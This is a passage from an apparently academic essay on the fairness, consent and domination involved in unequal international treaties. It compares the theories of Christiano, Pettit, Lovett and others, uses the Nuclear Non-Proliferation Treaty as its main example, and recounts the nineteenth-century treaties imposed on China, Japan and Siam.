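Christiano's standard of fairness comes from exchanges between individuals. He considers an exchange fair if both people had an equal capacity to bargain, which means equal access to the information they needed to understand their own interests, and an equal opportunity to refuse the deal or leave it. The things they exchange don't have to be of equal value, because people want different things and there is often no neutral way to compare them. Over a lifetime of bargains, people need only start out equal. Someone who knowingly gives up options in one deal can't then claim that lacking those options makes the next deal unfair.

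Equal capacity is the right standard only when the parties have equal stakes. A party's stakes are the range of ways the possible outcomes, including failure to agree, could affect its legitimate interests. Christiano distinguishes ex ante stakes, which a party has regardless of how resources are distributed, from actual stakes, which depend on what each party owns and could fall back on.

Suppose a rich country and a poor country, each with ten million people, are negotiating a trade agreement that would matter equally to both if they were equally rich. Their ex ante stakes are therefore the same. But if the talks failed, the rich country would lose 1 per cent of its national income and the poor country would lose 10 per cent, so the poor country's actual stakes are much higher. Christiano thinks bargaining power should be proportionate to ex ante stakes, which means these two countries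 should have equal power.

In practice the rich country will have more bargaining power. Each side can threaten to walk away, and the threat is more believable the less that side would lose by doing so. The rich country can hold out for most of the gains because failure would barely hurt it, while the poor country will accept almost any terms that are better than losing a tenth of its income. So the side that needs an agreement more has less influence over its terms. Christiano finds the same pattern in Karl Marx's account of wage labour, in which the worker's life depends on getting a job while the employer can manage without any particular worker.

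The imbalance partly corrects itself between parties with similar resources, because the one that cares less about an issue spends less effort on it and may let the other decide. But in international talks, the party with less at stake often has far more resources. Rich countries bring large teams of lawyers and economists to trade conferences, while poor ones often can't afford more than one representative.

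The same reasoning should apply to security. A small country whose neighbours might build nuclear weapons could need a non-proliferation treaty more than a superpower that can already deter an attack. If so, we should expect the terms to favour the superpower even if it never threatens anyone. This is a prediction about the NPT that we can test only against the treaty's negotiating record.

### Unfair conditions and unfair conduct

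Christiano distinguishes two ways a bargain can be unfair. Background conditions are unfair when the parties start with unequal capacities, whoever is to blame for the inequality. A party takes unfair advantage of another when it gets the other to do something for its benefit, and does so by violating a duty it owes the other.

Taking unfair advantage of someone and bargaining against an unfair background can each occur without the other. Someone who could easily save a drowning swimmer but demands a fortune first takes unfair advantage, even if the swimmer is rich and society has treated him well. An employer might deal honestly with a worker who never had a proper education. Her background is unfair, but he has not taken unfair advantage of her if he has done his duty to her. That duty may include doing something about her disadvantage, though probably not removing it altogether.

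Unfair advantage-taking can weaken an obligation without cancelling it. The swimmer who promised his rescuer a fortune owes him little of it. Christiano therefore allows obligations to vary in strength, whereas tests of coercion usually classify an agreement as either valid or invalid. This could matter when a treaty obligation conflicts with something else a government cares about. A state that a great power exploited during the talks might still have a duty to comply, but it would take less danger to override that duty.

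### Applying the standard to countries

Christiano thinks states' bargaining power should be proportionate to their population, other things being equal, because giving every state equal power would be unfair to people in large ones. Critics who object to two-tier treaties simply because all states ought to have equal power are therefore using a standard he rejects. The NPT also does badly by his standard, since Indonesia has about four times as many people as France, but only France has a permanent veto over amendments. Christiano does allow extra inequality if the international community needs it to make good decisions efficiently. It would be difficult to defend five permanent vetoes on that ground, since their main effect is to make decisions harder.

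Christiano argues that power should not be proportionate to wealth, because a sum a rich country would hardly notice can determine whether a poor one can afford primary education for its citizens. This is his reply to the objection that a trade agreement resembles a joint investment, in which those who put in more money get more votes. He makes an exception for a society that has knowingly chosen bad economic policies, but only within a single generation, and usually only if the society is a democracy, because otherwise too few of its people share responsibility for the choice.

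The hardest problem is that nobody can correct the inequalities between states. A government can pay for schools and basic needs so that its poorer citizens are better able to turn down a bad deal, but no world body can do this for poor states. Competition doesn't help much either, because there are too few states. A poor country that dislikes one rich partner's terms has few others to try. One advantage poor countries have is that their leaders don't experience the desperation of their poorest citizens and can hold out for longer, though those citizens suffer from the delay.

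Christiano suggests partial remedies. States at a conference can share information and negotiate in the open, where powerful states may be embarrassed to bargain too hard. Weak states can also form coalitions, which Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, compares to trade unions. But some of the least developed countries have felt that coalitions made up mainly of India, China and Brazil did not represent them well. Christiano concedes that states can't make negotiation fully fair at present, because that would require redistributing wealth through institutions that do not exist.

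If legitimacy required perfectly fair talks, no treaty would be legitimate. Christiano avoids this by saying that unfairness may reduce legitimacy by degrees. That seems right, but it makes the theory less decisive, because it doesn't specify how much unfairness a treaty can contain before its parties no longer have a duty to comply.

### When a state needs a reason to refuse

A morally mandatory aim is a goal that states have a duty to pursue together. Christiano lists keeping international peace and security, protecting people from the worst human rights violations, avoiding global environmental disaster, relieving severe poverty, and establishing a decent system of trade and finance. Nearly all states have endorsed these aims, and no state can achieve them alone.

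The philosopher Michael Blake objected that international obligations are more like the obligations of someone who deals with the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, than a citizen's obligations to a state. Christiano replied that nobody has a duty to help the Sierra Club, because people may choose among many good causes, but that states have no similar choice about whether to help keep the peace.

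Christiano still lets states refuse particular treaties, because it is so uncertain how to achieve the mandatory aims. Reasonable people disagree about how to end poverty, for instance, and different groups of states can learn by trying different methods. Ordinarily a state may decline or leave a treaty without saying why. But if the treaty sets up cooperation that a mandatory aim requires, Christiano holds that the state must explain adequately either that the treaty would not help and something else might work better, or that taking part would impose a crushing or severely unfair burden. The explanation doesn't have to be correct, so long as reasonable people could disagree about it.

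He rules out three kinds of explanation:

- An irrational explanation contradicts the vast majority of scientific opinion. An example is refusing a climate treaty because humans are not warming the planet, a belief that some 97 per cent of well-informed scientists reject.
- An unscrupulous explanation amounts to wanting the benefit of other states' efforts without contributing, or refusing to carry any share of the burden.
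- A self-defeating explanation insists on a different arrangement when having two would wreck the aim. A group of drivers might be right that everyone would be safer on the other side of the road, but they would cause havoc by switching on their own.

Christiano argues that a state that cannot adequately explain its refusal to join a treaty loses its immunity from obligation. Others may then press it to join, and perhaps even coerce it, if doing so is proportionate and prudent. He presents this as an extension of existing practice, and mentions nuclear non-proliferation treaties as agreements that states can leave only for a very good reason.

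It would have been unscrupulous for a government to refuse to join the NPT because it wanted its neighbours to give up nuclear weapons while it built its own. A government that refused because the treaty left five arsenals in place, and proposed a ban for everyone instead, would have had a much better explanation, since its objection concerned both fairness and security. Supporters of the NPT could still call this refusal self-defeating if a universal ban had no chance and holding out for one would have destroyed the only agreement available. But reasonable people could disagree about whether such a ban had a chance, so Christiano's standard seems to favour letting that government stay out. The same standard requires the nuclear-weapon states to give a better explanation than convenience if they refuse a disarmament timetable.

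Christiano leaves it to the community of states to judge whether a refusal is unreasonable, and acknowledges the danger of "neo-imperial imposition" by powerful states. The danger is serious for two-tier treaties, because the states best able to apply pressure are often those that the terms favour. As a safeguard, his theory counts a severely unfair cost as a good reason to refuse. A great power that attaches unfair terms to a worthy aim, such as preventing nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, therefore can't dismiss every objector as a free rider. But no impartial court exists to decide which costs are severely unfair.

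David Álvarez, another critic, argued that democracies are inherently biased towards their own citizens, so the consent of representative governments will keep producing bad results for poor foreigners. Christiano agrees that rich democracies have failed badly. On average they give less than the international target of 0.7 per cent of national income in development aid, and they subsidise their farmers at the expense of poor exporters. But some exceed the target, which he takes as evidence that the bias is not inherent. He also suggests that citizens care about distant compatriots partly because they have to negotiate with them, and that fairer international talks might have a similar effect. The variation in aid supports his first point. His second is more speculative, and it can't be tested unless powerful states accept fairer talks.

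### Good results without a fair agreement

Lefkowitz thinks Christiano makes "the perfect enemy of the good". Lefkowitz's own argument relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate over someone if that person would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Raz added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself.

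Lefkowitz argues that international rules can meet this standard fairly easily. Politicians generally know little about the people of other countries and have strong incentives to favour their own voters. A rule that is less biased than they are will help them treat foreigners more justly, even if nobody negotiated it fairly. States also need a way to recognise such rules. Lefkowitz borrows tests from Buchanan and Keohane, including openness, accountability and respect for basic human rights, because an institution that passes them is probably making a good-faith effort to be just.

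He adds that states owe compliance to the people it would protect. If he is right, a small state in the NPT owes its compliance to the people its bombs could kill, and it can't escape that duty by showing that a great power behaved badly during the talks.

Christiano accepts that good results can create some authority, but considers it weaker, partly because people disagree about what an institution's effects will be. He also asks why we shouldn't follow only an institution's good directions, even if most of its directions are good. His counterexample is based on a case by Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because a more committed scientist would otherwise run it better. He must treat their orders as binding to keep his job, and by keeping it he slows production. George therefore does better by obeying the Nazis, even though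 they clearly have no legitimate authority over him.

The counterexample works against the claim that doing better by obeying is enough by itself. It is less damaging to Lefkowitz, who argues that people living under a deeply unjust regime have no reason to think it understands justice better than they do. A frightened government that tries to follow only the good directions will struggle to tell which ones are good. It may convince itself that it needs a bomb when it would be safer without one, so a firm rule could serve it better than its own judgment in each crisis.

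This argument gives non-nuclear-weapon states a reason to keep their promise, but it does little to justify the division of states into two classes. The five nuclear-weapon states can also misjudge how much they need their weapons, and the NPT leaves that judgment largely to them.

### Consent as a way to stay out

Christiano thinks consent helps create a state's obligations. Besson denies this, following Raz's point that people can consent to do wrong. She thinks international law gets its authority mainly from coordinating states that need a common policy but reasonably disagree about which one to adopt. But she thinks a democratic state can withhold consent to avoid a moral duty that the law would otherwise impose, and that this exception gives its people an equal voice alongside other peoples.

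A state can't use the exception to escape absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on torture. The state's consent must be free, fair and informed, and only democracies may invoke the exception, although Besson says that all states could be considered democracies in the making. In *Law Beyond the State*, Besson (2017) defends the descriptive side of her view against the legal philosopher Liam Murphy, who argued that customary law binds new states without their agreement. She replies that a state can avoid a custom by objecting to it openly and persistently.

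Besson thinks fair procedures give states equal participation and voting rights, while Christiano thinks power should reflect population. Besson admits that equality between states is in tension with equality between individuals, and doesn't claim to have resolved this.

Her account also has an awkward consequence for weak states. If consent matters only because a state can avoid a duty by refusing it, a state that signed under pressure gains little by showing that its signature was flawed. Unless the pressure made the treaty itself invalid, the treaty may still bind the state because it coordinates everyone's conduct. The state could have avoided the duty only by refusing, and refusing would have done it too much harm.

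### What the right to refuse costs others

Besson and Christiano both want to keep a qualified right to refuse. *Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) argues that international law already gives states too much freedom to refuse. Its main example is a country whose factories pollute its neighbour. Suppose cleaner factories would cost the polluter 3 and benefit the neighbour by 10. Together they would gain 7, but the polluter will refuse because it would lose 3.

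Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose, and a Pareto improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. Requiring consent limits states to Pareto improvements. Suppose a cut in pollution would leave the polluter 3 worse off and its neighbour 10 better off. The neighbour could make this a Pareto improvement by paying the polluter 5, which would leave the polluter 2 better off and itself 5 better off. But such payments get harder to arrange as more states take part, and any of them can hold out for a bigger share. Guzman points out that 23 states negotiated the original world trade agreement after the Second World War, whereas the WTO had 153 members by the time he wrote and its latest round of talks had stalled.

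He considers a world legislature utopian and proposes instead that states give more weight to the non-binding rules and recommendations of international organisations and tribunals. He also accepts that consent is valuable evidence that a rule does more good than harm.

One of Guzman's own footnotes weakens that evidence. On one reading, the WTO's creation was a case of go-it-alone power, in which developing countries lost the option of keeping the old trading system. If so, their agreement gives no reason to think they ended up better off.

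Guzman argues persuasively that a universal veto can block rules the world needs, but total gains don't show who loses. A two-tier treaty could be a Kaldor–Hicks improvement because the great powers gain a lot and everyone else loses a little, and the losers would reasonably want compensation. Weakening the consent rule might also affect states unequally. Guzman notes that the permanent members' vetoes limit what the UN Security Council can do. If those vetoes survived while smaller states lost their right to refuse, the new rules would bind mainly the states that had the least say in them.

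### Rulers who do not represent their people

If consent matters because states answer to their people, a dictator's signature should count for less. Christiano thinks a government must be highly representative for its consent to have full moral effect. Guzman calls unrepresentative governments a serious problem, but thinks the international system must accept their authority unless it is willing to examine how each country governs itself.

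Other states give a great deal of power to whoever rules a country. Pogge (2006), in *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources*, identified four international privileges, which concern borrowing, treaties, arms and natural resources. Elsewhere he compares the resource privilege to the sale of stolen goods. If a gang seizes a warehouse and sells the contents, the buyer doesn't legally own them, but if a group overthrows an elected government and sells the country's oil, the buyer does, and courts everywhere will protect the purchase. Similarly, a country still owes the money its ruler borrowed after that ruler has spent it and gone. Pogge argues that these privileges encourage people to seize power and help them keep it.

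The treaty privilege lets a military junta ratify a treaty that will bind an elected government ten years later. On Christiano's reasoning, the people had no voice in the junta's decision, so it shouldn't create the kind of duty that a representative government's consent would. But it doesn't follow that the new government may build nuclear weapons that the treaty forbids. Unlike a dictator's debts, which make people repay money they may never have benefited from, a promise to forgo nuclear weapons may have led neighbouring countries to give up their own. If preventing nuclear war is a mandatory aim, the new government would also need an adequate explanation for leaving the treaty.

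The country may therefore have a duty to comply that does not depend on the junta's consent. Its people could still object to the unequal terms, because nobody entitled to speak for them accepted those terms. If an elected government later debated the treaty and decided to stay in, that would be much better evidence of the people's consent, provided leaving had been a realistic option.

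## Whether freely given consent ends domination

Suppose an elected government debates a treaty for a year, has a tolerable alternative, and joins because it likes the terms. Nobody threatened it and the talks were fair, so its country has an ordinary duty to keep its word. Ten years later, a powerful member can use its position under the treaty to cut off the country's fuel whenever it likes. Republicans think the government can still object to that member's power over its country, even though it can't complain about how it came to join.

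Republicanism in this sense is a tradition of thought that runs from defenders of the Roman Republic, such as Cicero, to the English and American revolutions. Its central idea is that people are free only if nobody can interfere at will with their basic choices. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) uses this idea to ask when a state's power over its citizens is justified, and he denies that their consent justifies it.

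### A contract that creates a master

Consent theories rely on an old Roman maxim that nobody wrongs a person who agrees to what is done. Pettit replies with the example of the slave contract, a marginal practice in classical Rome. A foreigner who wanted to live in Rome might agree to become someone's slave in return for being taken there. He enters the contract more or less voluntarily and gets what he wanted. Afterwards, his master can beat him or leave him in peace, regardless of what the slave wants. The slave's consent explains how the master got this power but doesn't limit it.

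A kind master still has the power to interfere, just as a friendly neighbour can still close a landlocked country's only railway. Pettit argues that even a virtuous ruler could become corrupt or give in to a moment of weakness, so the ruler's subjects depend on that virtue lasting.

A defender of consent can accept all this and still deny that the slave has a complaint. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Mill had argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can be "free not to be free". He reasoned that we respect people's choices because being able to choose is valuable to them, and a slavery contract ends all their later choices. Like Rousseau's argument, Mill's works well against total slavery but applies to few treaties.

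Pettit needs only the claim, weaker than Mill's, that someone can consent to a relationship and then suffer domination within it. The slave contract shows this, but not that a person who knowingly chose a master may later complain of having one. Perhaps the slave can't say that anyone cheated him, but he can ask for his release, and a master who refuses should have a better reason than that the slave once agreed. The case for release is stronger for a country, because of Rousseau's point about later generations.

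Some powers that we give other people over us differ from the master's. Pettit imagines that you keep flying abroad at weekends and can't afford it, so you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday you beg for it and the friend refuses. They are interfering with your choice but not dominating you, because they are following terms that you set.

A treaty can resemble either arrangement. A government that admits inspectors under rules it helped write, and can still help change, is in much the same position as the traveller. If a stronger state can decide for itself what the rules require, the government is closer to the foreigner in Rome.

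### An equal share of control

People might also consent to a state by staying in it when they could leave. Pettit thinks this could work in principle but not in practice, because moving is expensive and no country has to let them in. Even with open borders, citizens would gain little by leaving if every state dominated its people.

A state that leaves a treaty doesn't face the problem of borders, because it keeps its territory and doesn't need anyone to admit it. But Pettit's point about alternatives still applies, since a country that left the NPT would still face the same nuclear-armed states.

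Pettit requires that citizens share equally in controlling what the state does. Everyone must have equal access to a system of influence, and that system must constrain the state in ways that everyone is ready to accept. They don't have to agree on each decision or to have agreed to the system at the start. Pettit proposes a test for whether their control is strong enough. Suppose a planning decision lowers the value of your house. You can regard the loss as "just tough luck", like storm damage, if you had as much influence as anyone else and the authorities had to justify the decision by reasons that matter to everybody, but you have grounds for resentment if the decision reflects the will of someone you can't control.

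Pettit illustrates the kind of justification he wants with a committee whose members must defend each proposal with reasons that count from everyone's point of view, rather than simply bargain for as much as they can get. A member who can say only that a plan would benefit their own constituents loses the others' respect. Christiano wanted states to have fair shares of bargaining power, whereas Pettit's committee would bargain less. One advantage for a small state is that its delegation can still demand a public reason even if it can't credibly threaten to walk out.

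*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) extends the standard to peoples. A people is free if no other state, international agency or multinational company dominates it as a body, and its own state does not dominate its members. The people of a dictatorship are therefore not free, even if no foreign power dominates the country.

The tough-luck test gives different results for different NPT rules. If the IAEA's inspectors choose a plant by a published procedure and the visit halts production for a week, the government of the state that owns the plant can attribute the loss to bad luck, although it may still resent that only one class of states has to accept inspections. Suppose instead that 150 parties support an amendment and one nuclear-weapon state blocks it because it finds the change inconvenient. The 150 governments can trace the result to the will of one other government, and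 most of them have no veto. The amendment rule therefore fails the test, even if every party freely accepted it.

States might try to avoid this problem by fixing a treaty's rules in advance, leaving nobody any discretion. Pettit considers a domestic version, a state run by a robot with no will of its own. He objects that the robot couldn't adapt the law to changes in society, and that later generations would be subject to the will of whoever installed it unless they could reconsider the arrangement. The NPT's fixed cut-off date raises a similar difficulty. No government now decides who counts as a nuclear-weapon state, but the governments that wrote the definition still control who qualifies unless the parties can realistically change it.

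Equal control also affects what members owe. Pettit thinks a state's legitimacy gives citizens a duty to contest its laws within the system instead of trying to overthrow it. He doesn't think legitimacy gives them a duty to obey those laws. That duty, in his view, depends more on whether the laws are fair and help people coordinate. Protesters may engage in civil disobedience if they accept the penalty. By analogy, a party unhappy with a legitimate treaty could campaign for amendments, or even break a rule openly and accept the consequences, but should not try to wreck the treaty. Pettit thinks legitimacy comes in degrees, so this duty of restraint would be weaker in a treaty that gives some parties much less control than others.

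### What makes a state free

Laborde and Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State?* (2016), discuss powers that may not come from any treaty. They argue that globalisation gives states and private actors new opportunities to dominate states, and that people who live in a dominated state are themselves exposed to domination. A government might be free of foreign troops but still unable to tax large companies because they would move to a neighbouring country.

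On this account, a state needs a protective international order to be free, and refusing every treaty is not enough. In *Taking back control*, Jubb (2023) says that Laborde and Ronzoni want that order to include counter-power, meaning the capacity to resist stronger actors, as well as redistribution, democratisation, constitutional limits and regulation. The aim is to prevent "the erosion of sovereign control of citizens over their domestic institutions". *Free states for free citizens!?* says the position requires international institutions that themselves conform to state control, and contrasts it with the position of republicans who favour more global decision-making, or even a world federation.

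Consent therefore has a limited role. States may need to agree to binding rules to escape the power of a neighbour or an industry. But an agreement that hands their domestic institutions to a body their citizens can't control defeats that purpose, however freely the states made it. Pettit looks mainly at whether the people subject to a power share equally in controlling it. Laborde and Ronzoni add that the state needs enough protection from outside powers for its citizens' control at home to be effective.

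Jubb doubts that states can gain this protection while giving up so little. A state that joins a strong international body loses some democratic authority, and the body won't be accountable to that state's public alone and may not be accountable to any public. He cites the political scientist Peter Mair's account of the European Union, in which national politicians moved decisions to European institutions and voters lost interest in domestic politics. This made the politicians less secure at home, so they moved still more decisions abroad. If Mair is right, the politicians who consent to a treaty may be escaping their own voters' control.

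Ronzoni recognises part of the difficulty. As Jubb reports, she points out that avoiding domination means avoiding concentrations of power, yet restraining informal power requires concentrating some formal power. A non-proliferation inspectorate seems to face this problem. If it is too weak, it can't protect a small state from a neighbour's secret bomb, but a stronger one becomes another body that the small state has to worry about.

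### The cost of leaving

Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) makes it easier to measure how far a member is at others' mercy. Lovett argues that one party dominates another to the extent that the weaker party depends on the relationship, the stronger party has more power within it, and that power is arbitrary, meaning that effective rules known to everyone do not constrain it. The more a state would lose in practice by withdrawing from a treaty, the more dependent it is.

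Suppose two small countries belong to separate fuel treaties, each run by a great power. The treaties have the same withdrawal clause, which lets a member leave on three months' notice. One country has plenty of natural gas, and leaving would cost it $5 million a year. The other has built all its power stations around fuel that only its treaty supplies, and leaving would cost it $500 million a year.

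Each great power now demands a favour that would cost its small partner $50 million a year, and threatens to stop deliveries if it refuses. The country with gas would lose less by leaving, and a great power that knows this will probably not ask. The country with reactors would lose less by giving in, so its great power could keep adding demands until they cost almost $500 million a year. The exit cost therefore limits what the stronger party can extract. That limit is a hundred times higher for the country with reactors, even though a lawyer would find no difference between the two clauses.

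The two countries may have been equally able to leave the treaty when they signed it. Perhaps the second built its power stations later, because the treaty made fuel cheap, and became dependent on the treaty through a series of sensible decisions about electricity. Its free consent at signing is little evidence of whether it is dominated now.

A treaty may be hard to leave simply because it is very good for its members. If dependency were the same as domination, the most useful treaties would involve the most domination. Lovett avoids this result because he also requires that power be unequal and arbitrary. If the fuel treaty fixes prices and deliveries, and an independent tribunal can enforce them, the country with reactors is just as dependent, but the great power can't exploit that dependence in the same way.

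In arms control especially, making it easier for every member to leave could ruin a treaty. Each party to a non-proliferation treaty wants its neighbours to face serious consequences for leaving, because a promise they could drop without loss would give it little security. A better remedy for domination is to limit what the stronger parties can do to members that stay, for instance by having someone other than those parties decide whether a member has broken the rules.

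For Lovett, domination depends on how hard it is to leave now and whether rules constrain the stronger party, not on consent at entry. Suppose a treaty imposes harsh duties on small states, but everyone knows what the duties are and no great power can alter or ignore them. On Lovett's account, the treaty may be unjust without being a case of domination. Pettit is more demanding about who controls the rules, and would also ask whether the small states share equally in controlling the treaty.

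### The case for consent that a state can withdraw

Republicans may underrate continuing consent. If a state can leave whenever it likes, it chooses each year whether to stay, and this restrains the stronger parties, much as a customer's freedom to shop elsewhere restrains a shopkeeper. Lanoszka (2013), in *Beyond consent and coercion*, uses republican ideas to reach a conclusion friendlier to some unequal arrangements. He thinks scholars who classify hierarchies among states by their mix of consent and coercion would do better to ask whether the stronger state dominates.

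In a hierarchy of domination, the weaker state's freedom depends on the stronger one's preferences, and it can't leave peacefully by its own decision. In the alternative arrangement, the stronger state has something like "powers of attorney". It may even coerce the weaker state to advance a goal they have agreed on, but the weaker state can end the contract by withdrawing or letting it expire. Lanoszka applies the distinction to Soviet relations with Central and Eastern Europe and American relations with Western Europe during the Cold War. Two episodes illustrate the contrast. Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet troops crushed its government within days. When France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, American troops withdrew from the country.

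France was a rich country with its own nuclear weapons, so the episode doesn't show that a poorer ally could have done the same. Even a peaceful withdrawal might have ruined an ally that depended on American protection. Lanoszka's criterion distinguishes the two Cold War blocs well, but Lovett's measure is better for comparing treaties that nobody would enforce by military force.

A small state that can easily leave a treaty may still have no influence over its terms. A shopkeeper who loses one customer out of ten thousand has no reason to change the prices. Similarly, if a small state's departure would barely affect the great powers, its right to leave limits what they can take from it but doesn't give it a say in the rules. This protection is worth having, but it is less than Pettit's equal share of control.

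States also bind themselves because others will give something in return only for a promise they can rely on. Republicans do not object to this, since the traveller who hands over a passport also gains from a restriction. They disagree with a pure consent theorist only if the state later loses its share of control over the restriction's terms.

The strongest states would exist without any treaty, and might then be less restrained. Suppose the large neighbour that controls the landlocked country's railway signs a treaty that allows it to close the line only in emergencies, but lets it decide what counts as an emergency. The neighbour still dominates the small country to some extent, though less than before if it must now give notice and explain its decisions. Comparing the treaty only with an ideal one misses this improvement, but comparing it only with having no treaty is too lenient on the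 neighbour, which might have accepted an independent judge of emergencies if pressed.

### Whether the NPT created nuclear inequality

The five nuclear-weapon states had all tested weapons before the NPT existed, from the United States in 1945 to China in 1964, so the treaty did not create the difference between having the bomb and not having it. It made that difference a legal one and attached rights to it, including a permanent veto over amendments. It also obliges the five to negotiate towards disarmament, and Article I forbids them to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them.

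Whether the treaty increased a country's exposure to domination depends on what that country could have done without it. Tonga could not have built a bomb, so it gave up nothing it could use, and it gained if the treaty reduced the number of states that could threaten it. Sweden had a serious weapons research programme and might have narrowed the gap with the great powers, but under the treaty it promised to leave that gap in place. Sweden may still have gained overall, because other European countries made the same promise.

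The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could make a state capable of building nuclear weapons less equal to the five recognised nuclear powers, but also less vulnerable to its neighbours. Defenders who say the treaty merely recorded existing facts ignore the inequality it could add. Critics who blame it for the whole nuclear hierarchy are also wrong, because the five states would still have their arsenals if the treaty were abolished.

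A nuclear-armed state may be right that it can't safely disarm alone and still have no excuse for refusing to negotiate. Such a state might defend its arsenal with an argument that Pettit makes about the system of states. He thinks a state doesn't dominate its citizens merely by existing, because history produced the system and no state dares give up its power alone, for fear that others would take over its territory. A nuclear-armed government could similarly say that it dares not disarm alone. But Pettit's argument also relies on there being no agent to whom anyone could sensibly address a demand to end the system, whereas a handful of governments own the world's nuclear weapons, and five of them have a treaty duty to negotiate about giving them up.

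### Whether any arrangement could meet the standard

Thomas Simpson objected in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody could be free in the republican sense. For any person, some group of other people could overpower them by acting together. Laws don't remove this power, since they work only while enough people uphold them, and a strong enough coalition could set them aside. If freedom requires that nobody else have an unchecked power to interfere, even the citizens of the best possible republic are not free.

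The objection looks worse for small states. A country has fewer than 200 others to fear, and a few of them would be enough to overpower it. There is no world police force to stop them. Redrafting a treaty can't change this, so a republican who calls the NPT illegitimate because it leaves small states open to domination would seemingly have to say the same of every treaty.

Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson in 2018. The main republican answer is that people who could form a coalition don't yet dominate anyone. Pettit regards a group as an agent only if its members follow some procedure for settling its aims and judgments and are committed to acting on them. A crowd of strangers has no such procedure, so it can't decide to interfere with you. Its members might organise one day, but that makes domination only a possibility, and good institutions can make such a coalition harder to form.

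This answer is convincing for strangers in a large society but less so for great powers, which have foreign ministries and permanent channels for making joint decisions. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so they have a procedure for acting together. Their rivalry often prevents them from using it. This gives small states some protection, but they don't control the rivalry and can't count on it to last.

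Republicans can still use their standard to compare treaties, even if no treaty fully meets it. An amendment rule that gives five states a permanent veto leaves small states with less control than one that requires a large majority of all parties. Simpson's objection doesn't affect that comparison, but it does mean that a critic can't condemn a treaty simply by showing that some domination remains. The critic has to describe a feasible alternative that would leave less of it, and account for what the great powers would do if they refused to sign.

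## How international law treats coerced and unequal treaties

In the twentieth century, China and the Soviet Union argued that unequal treaties were void. Most lawyers rejected that argument, and a treaty can still bind a state that signed only because refusing would have ruined its economy.

### "Unequal" as a neutral term

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius introduced the idea of an unequal treaty into international law in 1625. According to Li's *Equal or Unequal* (2016), Grotius called a treaty equal if it gave both sides equal advantages, and he thought an unequal treaty could favour either side. If a strong state promised to help a weak one and asked for nothing in return, that treaty was unequal too. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel called a treaty unequal when the allies did not promise each other the same things "or things equivalent".

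These writers classified some treaties as unequal but did not think that made them void. Christian Wolff held that a treaty was valid, however inequitable its terms, if there was no defect in how the parties had agreed to it. Grotius accepted even the unjust terms that a victor imposes on a defeated enemy. The NPT is plainly unequal by Vattel's definition, since Mexico and the United States promise different things, but he would not have thought this released Mexico from its obligations.

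Li doubts that the classification was ever very useful. States seldom exchange like for like, and it is hard to compare the value of different concessions. A government may also have received something not recorded in the treaty, such as a loan or a promise of protection.

### The treaties with China, Japan and Siam

The term "unequal treaty" became an accusation because of a group of treaties that began with the Treaty of Nanking in 1842, after Britain defeated China in the First Opium War. Over the next three decades, Western governments made similar treaties with China, Japan and Siam. As Craven describes them, the treaties opened certain ports to foreign trade and fixed the duties local governments could charge. China could collect only 5 per cent on imports and Siam only 3 per cent, so neither could raise tariffs to protect new industries or increase revenue.

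The treaties also gave foreigners their own courts, an arrangement known as extraterritoriality. If a Chinese merchant had a claim against a British one in Shanghai, he had to take it to a British consul, who applied British law. None of the treaties gave Chinese consuls the same power over Chinese merchants in London.

A third common term was the most-favoured-nation clause, which gave each foreign power any privilege that the local government granted to another. If China opened a new port to France, British and American merchants could use it too, without their governments offering anything in return. These clauses made the system hard to dismantle. In July 1928, the United States gave up its tariff limits in a treaty that Japan dismissed as an "empty gesture". American merchants could still claim the low rates that Japanese merchants enjoyed, so China gained little until Japan did the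 same.

China signed most of its treaties after losing a war or while foreign troops were on its soil. Japan and Siam signed theirs without a war, but they knew what had happened to China. Townsend Harris, the American consul who negotiated Japan's treaty of 1858, relied on the prospect that Britain would use force if Japan conceded nothing. Fear could produce a treaty even when nobody had made a threat. In 1854, Japanese officials at Nagasaki offered a treaty to a British admiral because they believed his squadron had come to demand one, though he had apparently come to ask Japan to stay neutral in Britain's war with Russia.

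British governments presented themselves as defenders of equality. The Chinese emperor treated foreign envoys as bearers of tribute, and Britain's 1858 treaty with China exempted the British ambassador from any ceremony that implied inferiority. In 1929 the British government still explained the unequal treaties by saying that relations between equal states had been "entirely alien to Chinese modes of thought". Craven finds it odd that Britain, the stronger military power, claimed equality while China claimed superiority. He concludes that a state can insist on diplomatic equality while dominating its partner.

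### Why lawyers upheld treaties made by force

Nineteenth-century lawyers usually said that treaties bind because states consent to them, yet they upheld treaties that a defeated state had signed to stop an invasion. The American jurist Henry Wheaton tried to reconcile these positions in a textbook that advisers to the Chinese and Japanese governments used in translation. He wrote that the welfare of society requires contracts obtained by violence to be void, but also requires defeated nations to keep their promises, because wars could otherwise end only in "the utter subjugation and ruin of the weaker party".

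For Wheaton, then, consent mattered because respecting it did good, and he was willing to set it aside when peace required. This is a strong argument for upholding the terms that stop a war, but a much weaker defence of the whole treaty system in East Asia. Japan's 1858 treaty did not end a war, and even where a treaty did, the fighting could have stopped without allowing foreign courts indefinitely.

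Lawyers did treat a treaty as void when one side had coerced the other's negotiator. An envoy who signs at gunpoint isn't expressing his government's decision, whereas a government that asks for terms after losing a battle has at least made one. The International Law Commission is the group of lawyers who drafted the modern rules for the UN. In its *Summary record of the 826th meeting* (1966), one member describes such coercion as "an open, outright threat" that stops the representative from expressing his own will. Voiding the envoy's signature also carries less risk of prolonging a war, because his government can still send someone else to negotiate.

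Coercion of a negotiator can be hard to separate from coercion of the state, because a threat against the state can be used to bully the person signing. In March 1939, Hitler and Göring kept the exhausted Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, in Berlin overnight and threatened to bomb Prague if he did not sign a document placing his country under German protection. He signed.

### How the treaties ended

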